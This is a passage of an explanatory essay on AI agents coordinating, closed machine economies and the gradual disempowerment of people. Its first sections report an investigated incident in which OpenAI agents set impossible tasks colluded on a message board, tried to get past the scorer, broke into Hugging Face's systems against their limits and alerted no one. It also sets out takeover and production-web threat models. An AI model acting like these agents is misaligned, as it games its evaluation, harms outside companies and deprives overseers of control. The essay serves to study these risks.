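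But many of these volunteers gave up very little, because their tasks were impossible and they had almost no chance of passing by themselves. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". This doesn't explain every case, since some volunteers had a large budget left and many agents shared discoveries that were of no use to them.

That too has fairly ordinary explanations. Like the robots that evolved helpful signals, the OpenAI agents were mostly copies of one another and were not competing, since one agent's pass did not lower another's score. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some situations, so they may have applied that training where nobody wanted it.

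### Why they attacked, and the one that refused

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held back from using these flags because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Much of what they did next was an effort to get past this check, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never put it in place, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had.

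The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the notes of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30%. OpenAI's first account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

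Agents often recognised that their actions were outside their task. One noted that breaking into an outside company's systems was beyond its instructions, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

The investigators describe one agent that refused altogether. It worked out that another agent was probably behind some harmful files on Hugging Face and wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid. Others set themselves smaller limits. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data and put the idea to the board. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first obeyed.

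One agent taking part in a break-in abandoned a polite email because another agent objected. This is strange, but it fits how many of the agents behaved. They often deferred to the board and overrode the limits that people had set. None of them alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it, and some of these wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it.

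### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigation would cover. The three investigators spent six days in its offices, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks the intrusion is probably more important for judging the incident's seriousness, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also could not run the research model that made up most of the group. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In small trials, about 7% of the transcripts appeared to contain entries that agents had falsified.

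The biggest difficulty for Wijk and colleagues was the amount of text. Most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for a person to read in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

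The message counts are more reliable than the anecdotes because they come mostly from simple text searches. Even if some of the anecdotes exaggerate how well the agents worked together, over a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages that nobody had authorised.

### How far from a takeover?

Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks a takeover could happen if agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, drew newer and more capable models into it, and gained influence as the company handed more of its work to them. She expects the most advanced agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months. She acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people.

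In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress finds it most notable that researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting roughly 200 impossible tasks, and that the agents bypassed their constraints instead of failing gracefully. On this account, the test itself was largely at fault. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, puts more of the blame on AI companies, which in her view often ignore safety and security practices that other industries have long followed.

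Bernstein's point explains why the agents began to look for a way to cheat, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that they often recognised as out of bounds. It also isn't very reassuring, because people will keep setting impossible tasks by accident. Similar behaviour may have occurred elsewhere. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a preliminary analysis from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to a different task.

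Cotra's "50%" is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The agents would still have to hide from people looking for them and keep running after their budgets ran out, which may also be harder than the steps they had already taken. Hundreds of agents worked on getting past the scorer, but they never found a general way to do it in the days the investigators studied. A large share of the runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

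Of the three episodes, only this one gives the worry much support. It is strong evidence for the first claim in the chain, that machines can coordinate unaided, because the people responsible had tried to prevent any coordination. It also supports the fear of losing control. OpenAI's staff still had the power to stop the agents, but for days they did not use it because, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they had not noticed what was happening.

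The attack benefited no one, including OpenAI, which was left with useless test results. But it is only a small example of a system that stops serving people, because the agents were still trying to score well on a test people had set, and nothing suggests they had found another goal.

The episode is no evidence that the agents could do without human labour. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI paid for the electricity. To keep running without the company, agents would have to steal computing power or pay for it, and to pay for it they would have to produce something that people or other machines would buy.

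## Could machines produce and trade in a loop that leaves people out?

A runaway group of agents that sold its services to people would still need people as customers. In a closed production loop, the customers would also be machines, and the machines would together make everything they used, so they would not need people. Nobody has built such a loop, but writers have argued for years about whether one could arise and who would get what it produced.

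### Robots that buy no cars

In a well-known story, Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated car factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, thinks the story is probably apocryphal, but he builds an argument on it in an essay on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The argument has two premises:

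1. If a given trend in automation continues, it will push people off the loop.
2. The loop is unsustainable without people.

The trend therefore leads to something unsustainable. Danaher uses "loop" to mean a relation in which two groups need each other, a broader idea than the engineer's loop of decision and action.

His main example is producing and consuming. Producers need customers, and customers need the wages they earn by producing. Machines can take over both roles, such as when a refrigerator orders food from a shop's robot and pays for it.

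Machines form another loop when they write and read text. Google's ranking program affects which web pages people see, so bots fill pages with text meant to rank highly, and other bots click on them. Often no person writes or reads the text.

Danaher's last loop joins those who govern and those who are governed. Smart contracts, agreements that programs carry out automatically, can release money when one device signals another. He imagines organisations in which machines both make the rules and follow them, while people take no part.

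Calling a loop "unsustainable" can mean that it breaks down, as a currency does in hyperinflation when people stop accepting it, or that it carries on but loses its point. Programs could write for other programs forever, but some people would deny that this was language because nobody would mean anything by it.

Danaher doubts both premises. Production has many stages, from finding out what people want to learning from what sold, and companies rarely automate all of them. Machines also tend to move people into other work, though he warns that the remaining work may be scarce and passive. On the second premise, he sees no reason why bots could not keep writing advertisements, and mentions that a basic income might keep capitalism going without wages. He adds that if machines could themselves benefit, a loop without people might have a point.

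He also wondered whether his three loops were similar enough to analyse together, and they probably aren't. The refrigerator takes over an errand, but a person still drinks the milk. If the household moved away and the refrigerator kept ordering, the orders would serve no one, and they would stop when the bank account ran out. Someone also pays for the bots that write for other bots, hoping that a person will eventually see an advertisement. Both loops depend on money from people, and a loop without that money would have to supply itself to continue.

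### Steel and mining robots

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a simple loop of this kind in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough. The two companies could trade forever, filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted.

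Alexander gave no quantities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore to make 10 tonnes before it wears out. Replacing it leaves 8 tonnes, which could become bicycles and bridges for people, or four more robots.

If people take *c* tonnes from each robot's output, the number of robots multiplies in each robot lifetime by

(10 − *c*) ÷ 2

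If people take all 8 spare tonnes, the number of robots stays the same. If they take 4, it triples each lifetime. If they take nothing, it grows fivefold each lifetime, so one robot becomes 9,765,625 after ten. If they take more than 8, the robots die out.

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much steel it uses to make steel. Making a tonne wears out a tenth of a robot, and each robot contains 2 tonnes of steel, so each tonne made uses up 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 tonnes. The loop produces a surplus as long as this figure is below 1.

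With more products, the loop must make more of every input than it uses up, and a surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that each robot also needs a chip, and that making four chips wears out one robot. Out of every four robots, one now makes chips and the other three together mine 30 tonnes of steel. Replacing all four takes 8 tonnes, which leaves 22, or 5.5 per robot instead of 8. If making a single chip wore out a whole robot, every robot would have to make chips and none could mine, so the loop would fail even though a robot could mine five times the steel it contained.

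A loop that passes this test can run without people's labour, but whom it serves depends on who has a claim on its output. A field of wheat produces its own seed, and because somebody has a claim on the harvest, the farmer sows part of it and people eat the rest. Grass on an abandoned building site also reproduces, but it feeds nobody. In the steel loop, people who own the companies can take the 8 tonnes as a dividend, and a government that taxes the companies can build bridges. If no person has a claim on the steel, the same machines can turn all of it into more machines.

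People could also try to buy the steel, but buyers are in a weaker position than owners, who don't have to offer anything for it. The two companies can trade each robot for anywhere between 2 and 10 tonnes of steel, because a robot takes 2 tonnes to make and brings in 10. If they trade at 6 tonnes, each company gains 4. Neither needs a human customer, so a person who wants steel has to offer something the companies would rather have.

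### Why would anyone build such a loop?

Alexander thought that a loop serving nobody should arise only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, because no other companies existed. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, so every chain of suppliers ends with a person who wants something. A rich person could pay for a loop that served no one, but would have no reason to.

He also expected people to remain the ultimate shareholders. A company may be owned by a fund, and that fund by another fund, but the original money came from people. He was unsure of this and added "is this right?"

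When companies own each other's shares, people can be entitled to all the profits but have little control. Suppose that two companies each buy 90% of the other's shares, and people own the remaining 10% of each. If both companies paid out all their profits, people would eventually receive everything, because they would get a tenth of each payout and the rest would be paid out again. But people would have only a tenth of the votes in each company, so they could not make either one pay out anything. Many countries restrict circular ownership or the votes that come with it. People's protection therefore comes from company law, and having put up the first money would not be enough.

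The accident that worried Alexander was a slow drift. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the people at the end of the chain, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine might end up doing something that no person wants. If each layer got 99% right and the errors simply multiplied, only about 37% would survive a hundred layers. His example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays in price data. He could not tell which human need they would serve. (He also linked to the runaway price of the fly book, though that loop produced no books.)

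Errors in a supply chain don't usually keep multiplying, because a steelmaker that delivers the wrong steel loses its customer. Errors could more plausibly multiply if the customer is a program with a badly chosen target, because it might keep buying the wrong thing as long as it has money.

Alexander also worried about automated companies that still had human shareholders. A program told to maximise shareholder value might raise the value of the shares while harming the shareholders, for example by polluting a river they drank from. Such a company could also be hard to punish. He imagined a ride-hailing program that took payment in cryptocurrency and rewarded anyone who gave it computing power, so it would keep running even if the police arrested its author.

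He called all of this speculation and did not expect the future to look like it. He thought AI far more capable than people would probably arrive before such an economy had time to form.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told a longer story about what he called the production web, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another. It goes roughly like this:

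1. Software firms sell a program that assists managers, and it turns out to be able to do most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that use it work faster, so their rivals have to adopt it or fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with factories that can build almost anything. Together they need no input from outside.
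4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. People meanwhile get a great wealth of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies have harmed anyone.
6. People finally realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out, and humanity dies.

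Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them because business is moving elsewhere. Both versions end the same way as the original. He argues that competition drives the process whichever company moves first and whichever job it automates first.

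Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, no matter who is in front. Somebody who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind. Similarly, shutting down one company may achieve little if a rival takes its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

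In his fastest version, which takes a little over a year, automated organisations build free houses for people and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise demand regulation. Nearly everybody is delighted. The speed is hard to believe, but the story shows well how people can benefit without having control, and so be unable to make the benefits last.

The variations clarify what Critch means, but they aren't evidence that he is right, because he wrote all of them with the same ending. The story also has a gap before its last step, when companies that people own, and that have been supplying people generously, stop doing so. Competition explains why the companies automate, but it is less clear why it would make them stop paying their owners.

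### Must a company abandon its shareholders to compete?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), objected in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that a company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce just as efficiently. Competition would force the company to produce and invest, but would not determine who received the proceeds. If the shareholders got nothing, he argued, the company's own AI must have failed them, and aligning each individual system better would prevent the disaster.

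A company in the steel loop might lose little growth by giving people a modest share of its steel. Suppose two companies each run a complete loop and start with one robot. One reinvests all 10 tonnes that a robot mines, and the other gives people half a tonne and reinvests the rest. The first company's robots multiply by 5 in each robot lifetime, and the second's by 4.75. After six lifetimes, the first company has 15,625 robots and the second has about 11,500. The second company's share of all robots has fallen from 50% to 42%, but it now gives people more than 11,000 times as much steel as it did at the start. Christiano made a similar argument about savings and concluded that owners who want only growth would overtake the others very slowly.

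If the second company gave people a larger payout of 4 tonnes per robot, it would have only 729 robots after six lifetimes, less than 5% of the total. People would still get far more steel than before, but they might have trouble if both companies were bidding for the same land and ore.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to operate with fewer. The program may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The owners lose control through a series of such approvals. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to make a deal, and competition law may prevent one.

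The steel numbers give some support to Critch here. Suppose that the second company reinvests everything but spends time on checks, so that each robot lifetime takes 5% longer. When its rival has 15,625 robots, it has about 9,900. On these numbers a 5% delay costs more than giving away 5% of the steel, so a board under pressure might keep its dividend and give up its oversight. (Real companies grow much more slowly than this, which makes both costs smaller.)

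Christiano did not accept that such a program started out nearly aligned. He argued that it is a typical example of misalignment if it keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what the board really wants. So the two disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Another commenter guessed that they also had different expectations about how hard the checks would be. If a few people can check a company's AI in a couple of days, competition gives a board little reason to stop checking. But if the checks take a large fraction of the effort of training the system, a careful company could fall far behind.

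Critch and Christiano also discussed whether automated companies would cooperate against people's interests. Critch suggested that they might bargain more successfully over simple aims, such as higher production, than over complicated ones, such as preserving what people value. Christiano asked for a concrete example and pointed out that a company that gave its methods to rivals for free would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Such an agreement is possible, but it wouldn't by itself hurt anyone else.

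Another participant argued that a few governments and other powerful actors could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident. His estimate, which he didn't derive from a model, was at least a 10% chance that this century rival cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

Christiano has the better argument about competition by itself, since competition doesn't prevent a company from paying its owners. But his reply depends on AI that reliably does what its owners want, and Critch's scenario requires only that owners stop checking their AI before they know whether it does. That is easy to imagine after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

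### Lost wages and lost customers

A loyal company mainly benefits people who own shares. Most people live on wages, so Reuther's question about who will buy the cars still applies. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) asked why companies would keep replacing workers if they could all see that they were losing customers.

Their answer is that each company keeps the whole cost saving from automation but bears only part of the lost sales. Suppose that a worker costs $1,000 a week and an AI system that does her job costs $300, so replacing her saves $700. Suppose also that laid-off workers recover 30% of their income through new jobs or benefits, and that workers spend half of their income on what these companies sell. Each layoff then reduces the companies' combined sales by

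0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $1,000 = $350 a week

If there are seven equal companies, the one that lays her off loses $50 of this and its rivals lose the other $300 between them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions in their illustrations, and the dollar amounts just make them easier to follow.

In the model, each further job is harder to hand over to AI. Suppose the extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $1,000 a week for the last. A company deciding for itself automates until this cost reaches $700 − $50 = $650, which means 65% of its jobs. If all seven companies decided together, they would stop at $700 − $350 = $350, or 35%.

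This hurts owners as well as workers. Compared with no automation, profit per original job rises by about $61 a week if every company automates 35% of its jobs, but by only about $16 if every company automates 65%. With a very large number of companies, each automates 70% of its jobs, twice the rate that would be best for them jointly, and on these numbers the gain in profit disappears. A monopoly would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

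Foresight doesn't prevent this, because automating up to that point is profitable for each company whatever the others do. If companies agreed to hold back, each would have a reason to break the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that AI that produces more per job widens the gap. Each company automates further to take sales from its rivals, but none gains because they all do it.

They then compare remedies. A tax of $300 a week on each automated job would make every company count the harm to its rivals, and all would stop automating at 35%. Retraining and giving workers shares in the profits would narrow the gap. A basic income would support people who lost their jobs, but it would not change how much companies automate, because a company would get the extra sales whether it automated or not. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little rather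 than too much.

The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Workers may spend half of their income on consumer goods and services overall, but probably not on the products of one industry. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on what the companies sell, and the gap narrows when they do. In the model, companies still sell everything they make, only at a lower price. So the model gives a reason to expect too much automation, but it doesn't show that the economy would stop, as Danaher's second premise, taken literally, requires.

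Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block as a sign that companies are already heading this way. The payments company cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. This is weak evidence, because a company can have several reasons for cutting jobs and may prefer to talk about the most flattering one.

### When the customers are machines

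The layoff trap also leaves out sales between companies. These sales offer an answer to Reuther's point that robots don't buy cars, since a mining company can buy trucks.

Alexander's essay describes how a company might come to sell to other companies instead of people. In the essay's example, a firm makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The firm replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with programs and robots, and each change raises its profit. Then an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the firm stops making batteries for the mother's car and makes them for trucks that carry raw materials between factories.

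Economists call a company's demand for batteries derived demand, because the company wants them only to make or move something else. Normally a chain of derived demand ends with a person who wants the final product, but in a closed loop it would lead only to other companies. Companies could then keep selling after people had lost their wages. That would save the companies from the layoff trap, but people would lose some bargaining power because no company would need them as customers.

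Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied machines as economic participants in their own right. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he imagined an observer from another galaxy watching people and machines interact. The observer sees people carrying little black boxes and constantly checking them, and can't tell who is in charge. This is a fair reason not to judge control from behaviour alone, but the observer could learn a lot by finding out who had paid for the boxes and who could easily throw one away.

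Korinek foresees that highly intelligent machines, or people enhanced by technology, may control a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school. Moravec had made much the same argument about robot industries.

Suppose a family spends $100 a week on food, of which $30 pays the rent on farmland. An automated company wants the same land for solar panels and offers $120 a week. If the farmer has to match that, the family's food will cost $190. Cheap robots might reduce the other $70 to almost nothing, but the family would still pay more than before. If the family owned the land, it would receive the $120 and could buy food grown elsewhere, as long as companies had not bid up the price of all farmland. So an abundance of manufactured goods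 would not protect people who owned nothing scarce.

Korinek told Darden that some of what his model predicts is already visible. The article reports that the human-driven economy had been fairly stagnant for a decade, while the machine-driven economy had grown at double-digit rates for two decades. But rapid growth in machine-driven business doesn't mean that people are losing out. A data centre that streams films may grow quickly because viewers want more films. Showing that the economy was leaving people out would require tracing what the machines produced and finding that less of it was reaching people.

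Korinek's talk *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026) describes AI moving from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. He places it after earlier artificial entities, such as governments, corporations and markets, which people created and which developed "interests of their own". People have tried to control those entities for centuries, with mixed success, largely through rules about property, votes and taxes.

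No one yet knows whether such rules would work for AI agents. In a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) list the institutions that markets with AI agents might need as a subject that still requires research. For the steel loop, the most important institutions would be those that enforce a claim. A shareholder who doesn't receive her 8 tonnes has to go to a court, and the court needs officers who can take the steel from a company that refuses to hand it over.

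## Would institutions still serve people whose work they no longer needed?

For now, a shareholder who is owed 8 tonnes of steel would rely on a human judge to order its collection and human officers to carry it out. A government could replace them with machines, just as the steel companies replaced their workers. The shareholder would still have her legal claim, but enforcement would depend on whether the government still had a reason to look after her.

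Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and other institutions could lose that reason. They describe a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens by steps, without a sudden takeover or any plot among machines. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
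2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its money to change the law.
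6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The influence people have because others need their work is harder to notice than votes or boycotts, since no society has ever been without it.

### What people get for being needed

A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, though the farmers and shippers who supply it have never heard of her. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain how an economy serves people without anyone intending it. The suppliers want her money, and she has money mainly because she works. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend and so less influence over what companies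 make. Strikes would no longer work, and boycotts would lose most of their force, because a boycott hurts a company only if the people taking part would otherwise have bought something.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to this need. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, and because they may refuse orders, it cannot treat their families too badly.

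Culture also depends on people, because beliefs and customs spread from person to person. A belief or custom that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could also write, pass on and take in ideas, a harmful belief could outlast the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and defensive character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case shows how easily machines can reproduce a pattern, but it is weak evidence that culture is moving beyond human control, because people spread the story and AI companies now usually adjust their models to keep the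 character from appearing.

The obvious objection to the fifth premise is that institutions also keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax automated companies and give people the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would move the problem to the government. People who lived on an allowance instead of paying taxes could no longer put pressure on the state by withholding money, and the state could cut off their income. They would come to depend on the government just as it had less reason to listen to them.

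### Losing influence while getting richer

People could lose influence without becoming poorer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people decide how to use 90 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 2,000 units and people decide how to use 180, they have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 9%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. In some ways these cultures produce more art and reach more people than ever, but they have little influence in the states around them.

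In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, as Moravec and Korinek feared, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Laws might also become so complex that nobody could follow them without a machine's help.

Relative disempowerment is not obviously a catastrophe, since a family whose income has doubled may not mind that data centres use most of the country's electricity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would still have lost the ability to direct most of the economy's resources towards ends they chose. Relative disempowerment can also become absolute, which is a more practical reason to mind. The 180 units will no longer buy a good life if someone uses the other 1,820 to bid up the price of land.

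### Why loyal machines might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its maker or user wanted. For example, a finance ministry's AI might look for savings, a tobacco company's AI might win over legislators, and an insurer's AI might find reasons to turn down expensive patients. A smoker could then lose her insurance and later her state benefits, even though each system did exactly what its user asked.

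Christiano's reply to Critch, that owners would get nothing only if their own AI failed them, also applies here. It is persuasive for people who have an AI working for them and some power for it to use. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent ordinary people's interests. But a delegate can't bargain for someone who has nothing to offer or withhold. Loyal AI would probably help most early on, by warning people of the danger while they could still act on it.

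### Does influence come from being needed?

Being needed does not by itself give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South could not have run their estates without enslaved workers, yet those workers had no vote and no right to leave. Workers have influence if they can withhold their work, which depends on the law, how well they are organised and who has the weapons.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats of revolt. AI that could do every job would remove the financial reason.

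As a made-up example, suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, which raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $120,000, a gain of $20,000. If AI reduces the increase in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back $15,000 and loses $85,000. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone would have an incentive to fund the schools. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school, but one that needed the parents' votes might well keep it open.

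### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, the income from a resource such as oil, rather than on taxes from their citizens. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to come to rely on taxes from AI companies much as these states rely on oil. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

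Resource-rich autocracies can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received about $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

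*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) argues, based on Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, that rulers of oil states pay for welfare when subversive movements threaten to bring them down. If this is right, Omanis got better public services because they could endanger their ruler, even though he didn't need their taxes.

Drago and Laine accept that this explanation fits most of the Gulf monarchies, but it doesn't reassure them much, because a ruler who gives way to a threat can change his mind once the threat has passed. AI surveillance might also let him find rebels early, and cheap armed drones might let him defeat them.

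Researchers disagree about how much oil harms politics in general, but Ross's 2013 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. Among studies of existing democracies, some found that oil made governments more stable, some found no effect, and some found that it could help bring down democracy in poorer countries.

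One common explanation is that a government that doesn't depend on people's taxes doesn't have to listen to them. Ross found some support for this in comparisons between countries, though the correlations were fragile. He also describes a field experiment by Paler in the Indonesian district of Blora, where a treatment about taxation led people to monitor public officials more closely, but one about windfall income did not. So part of the problem may be that citizens seem to watch public money less carefully when they don't think of it as their own.

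Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that something else might cause both oil dependence and autocracy. A badly governed country may depend on oil because few other businesses can survive there. When they used data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences between countries, the link disappeared or reversed. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries and began collecting most of the profits. Once they allowed for this change, the link returned. If they are right, the effect of AI profits on politics may depend heavily on whether governments, shareholders or foreign companies receive them.

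Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They think oil's harm to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies last. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resources helped make them rich. Ross counts Mexico's oil wealth as modest, so Mexico doesn't contradict his finding about countries with very high oil income. But these cases do count against a general rule that governments neglect people once they have another source of money.

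Norway is the most encouraging example. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had built before it found oil. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where they announced *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but Drago and Laine also cite a broader study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. On this evidence, an established democracy living on AI profits would have a reasonable chance of following Norway.

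The comparison with oil states has a serious limit, because even the richest of them needs people to run its offices, police its streets and serve in its army. Norway also gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Oil states therefore provide evidence about how governments behave when they depend less on taxing people's work, but not about how they behave when they no longer need people to carry out their orders.

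### Pensioners, children and shareholders

Institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners have stopped working, but they vote, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Children can't vote or strike, but their parents act for them and governments expect them to work later. People whose disabilities are too severe for them ever to work are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because nobody expects a financial return from helping them. Many governments support them anyway, though often not generously.

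An institution can serve people without needing their work. But those people rely on others who do work, pay taxes and run the offices that send out the payments. It is much easier for a household to support one member who earns nothing than to manage when nobody earns anything and it needs savings or outside help.

Shareholders have savings and receive dividends whether or not they are useful. An heir who has never visited a company receives as much per share as its founder. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, however, so this is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will go hungry. People who own nothing would not have this income and might have to rely on charity, like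 the retired horses at the sanctuary, which live well for as long as somebody wants to keep them.

Votes are a better protection because everyone has one, and a pensioner's counts as much as an engineer's. But elections work only if officials report the result honestly and soldiers refuse to help a losing ruler stay in office. It would therefore probably be safer for machines to replace people in other jobs than in the police, the army and the civil service. An elected government with automated factories and human police would be in something like Norway's position. A ruler whose police were machines that obeyed only him would no longer need the human police that even the most brutal dictators have relied on.

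### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's account, smaller harms such as manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations build up until society is too weak to withstand a shock. Her account ends in collapse, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep running very efficiently.

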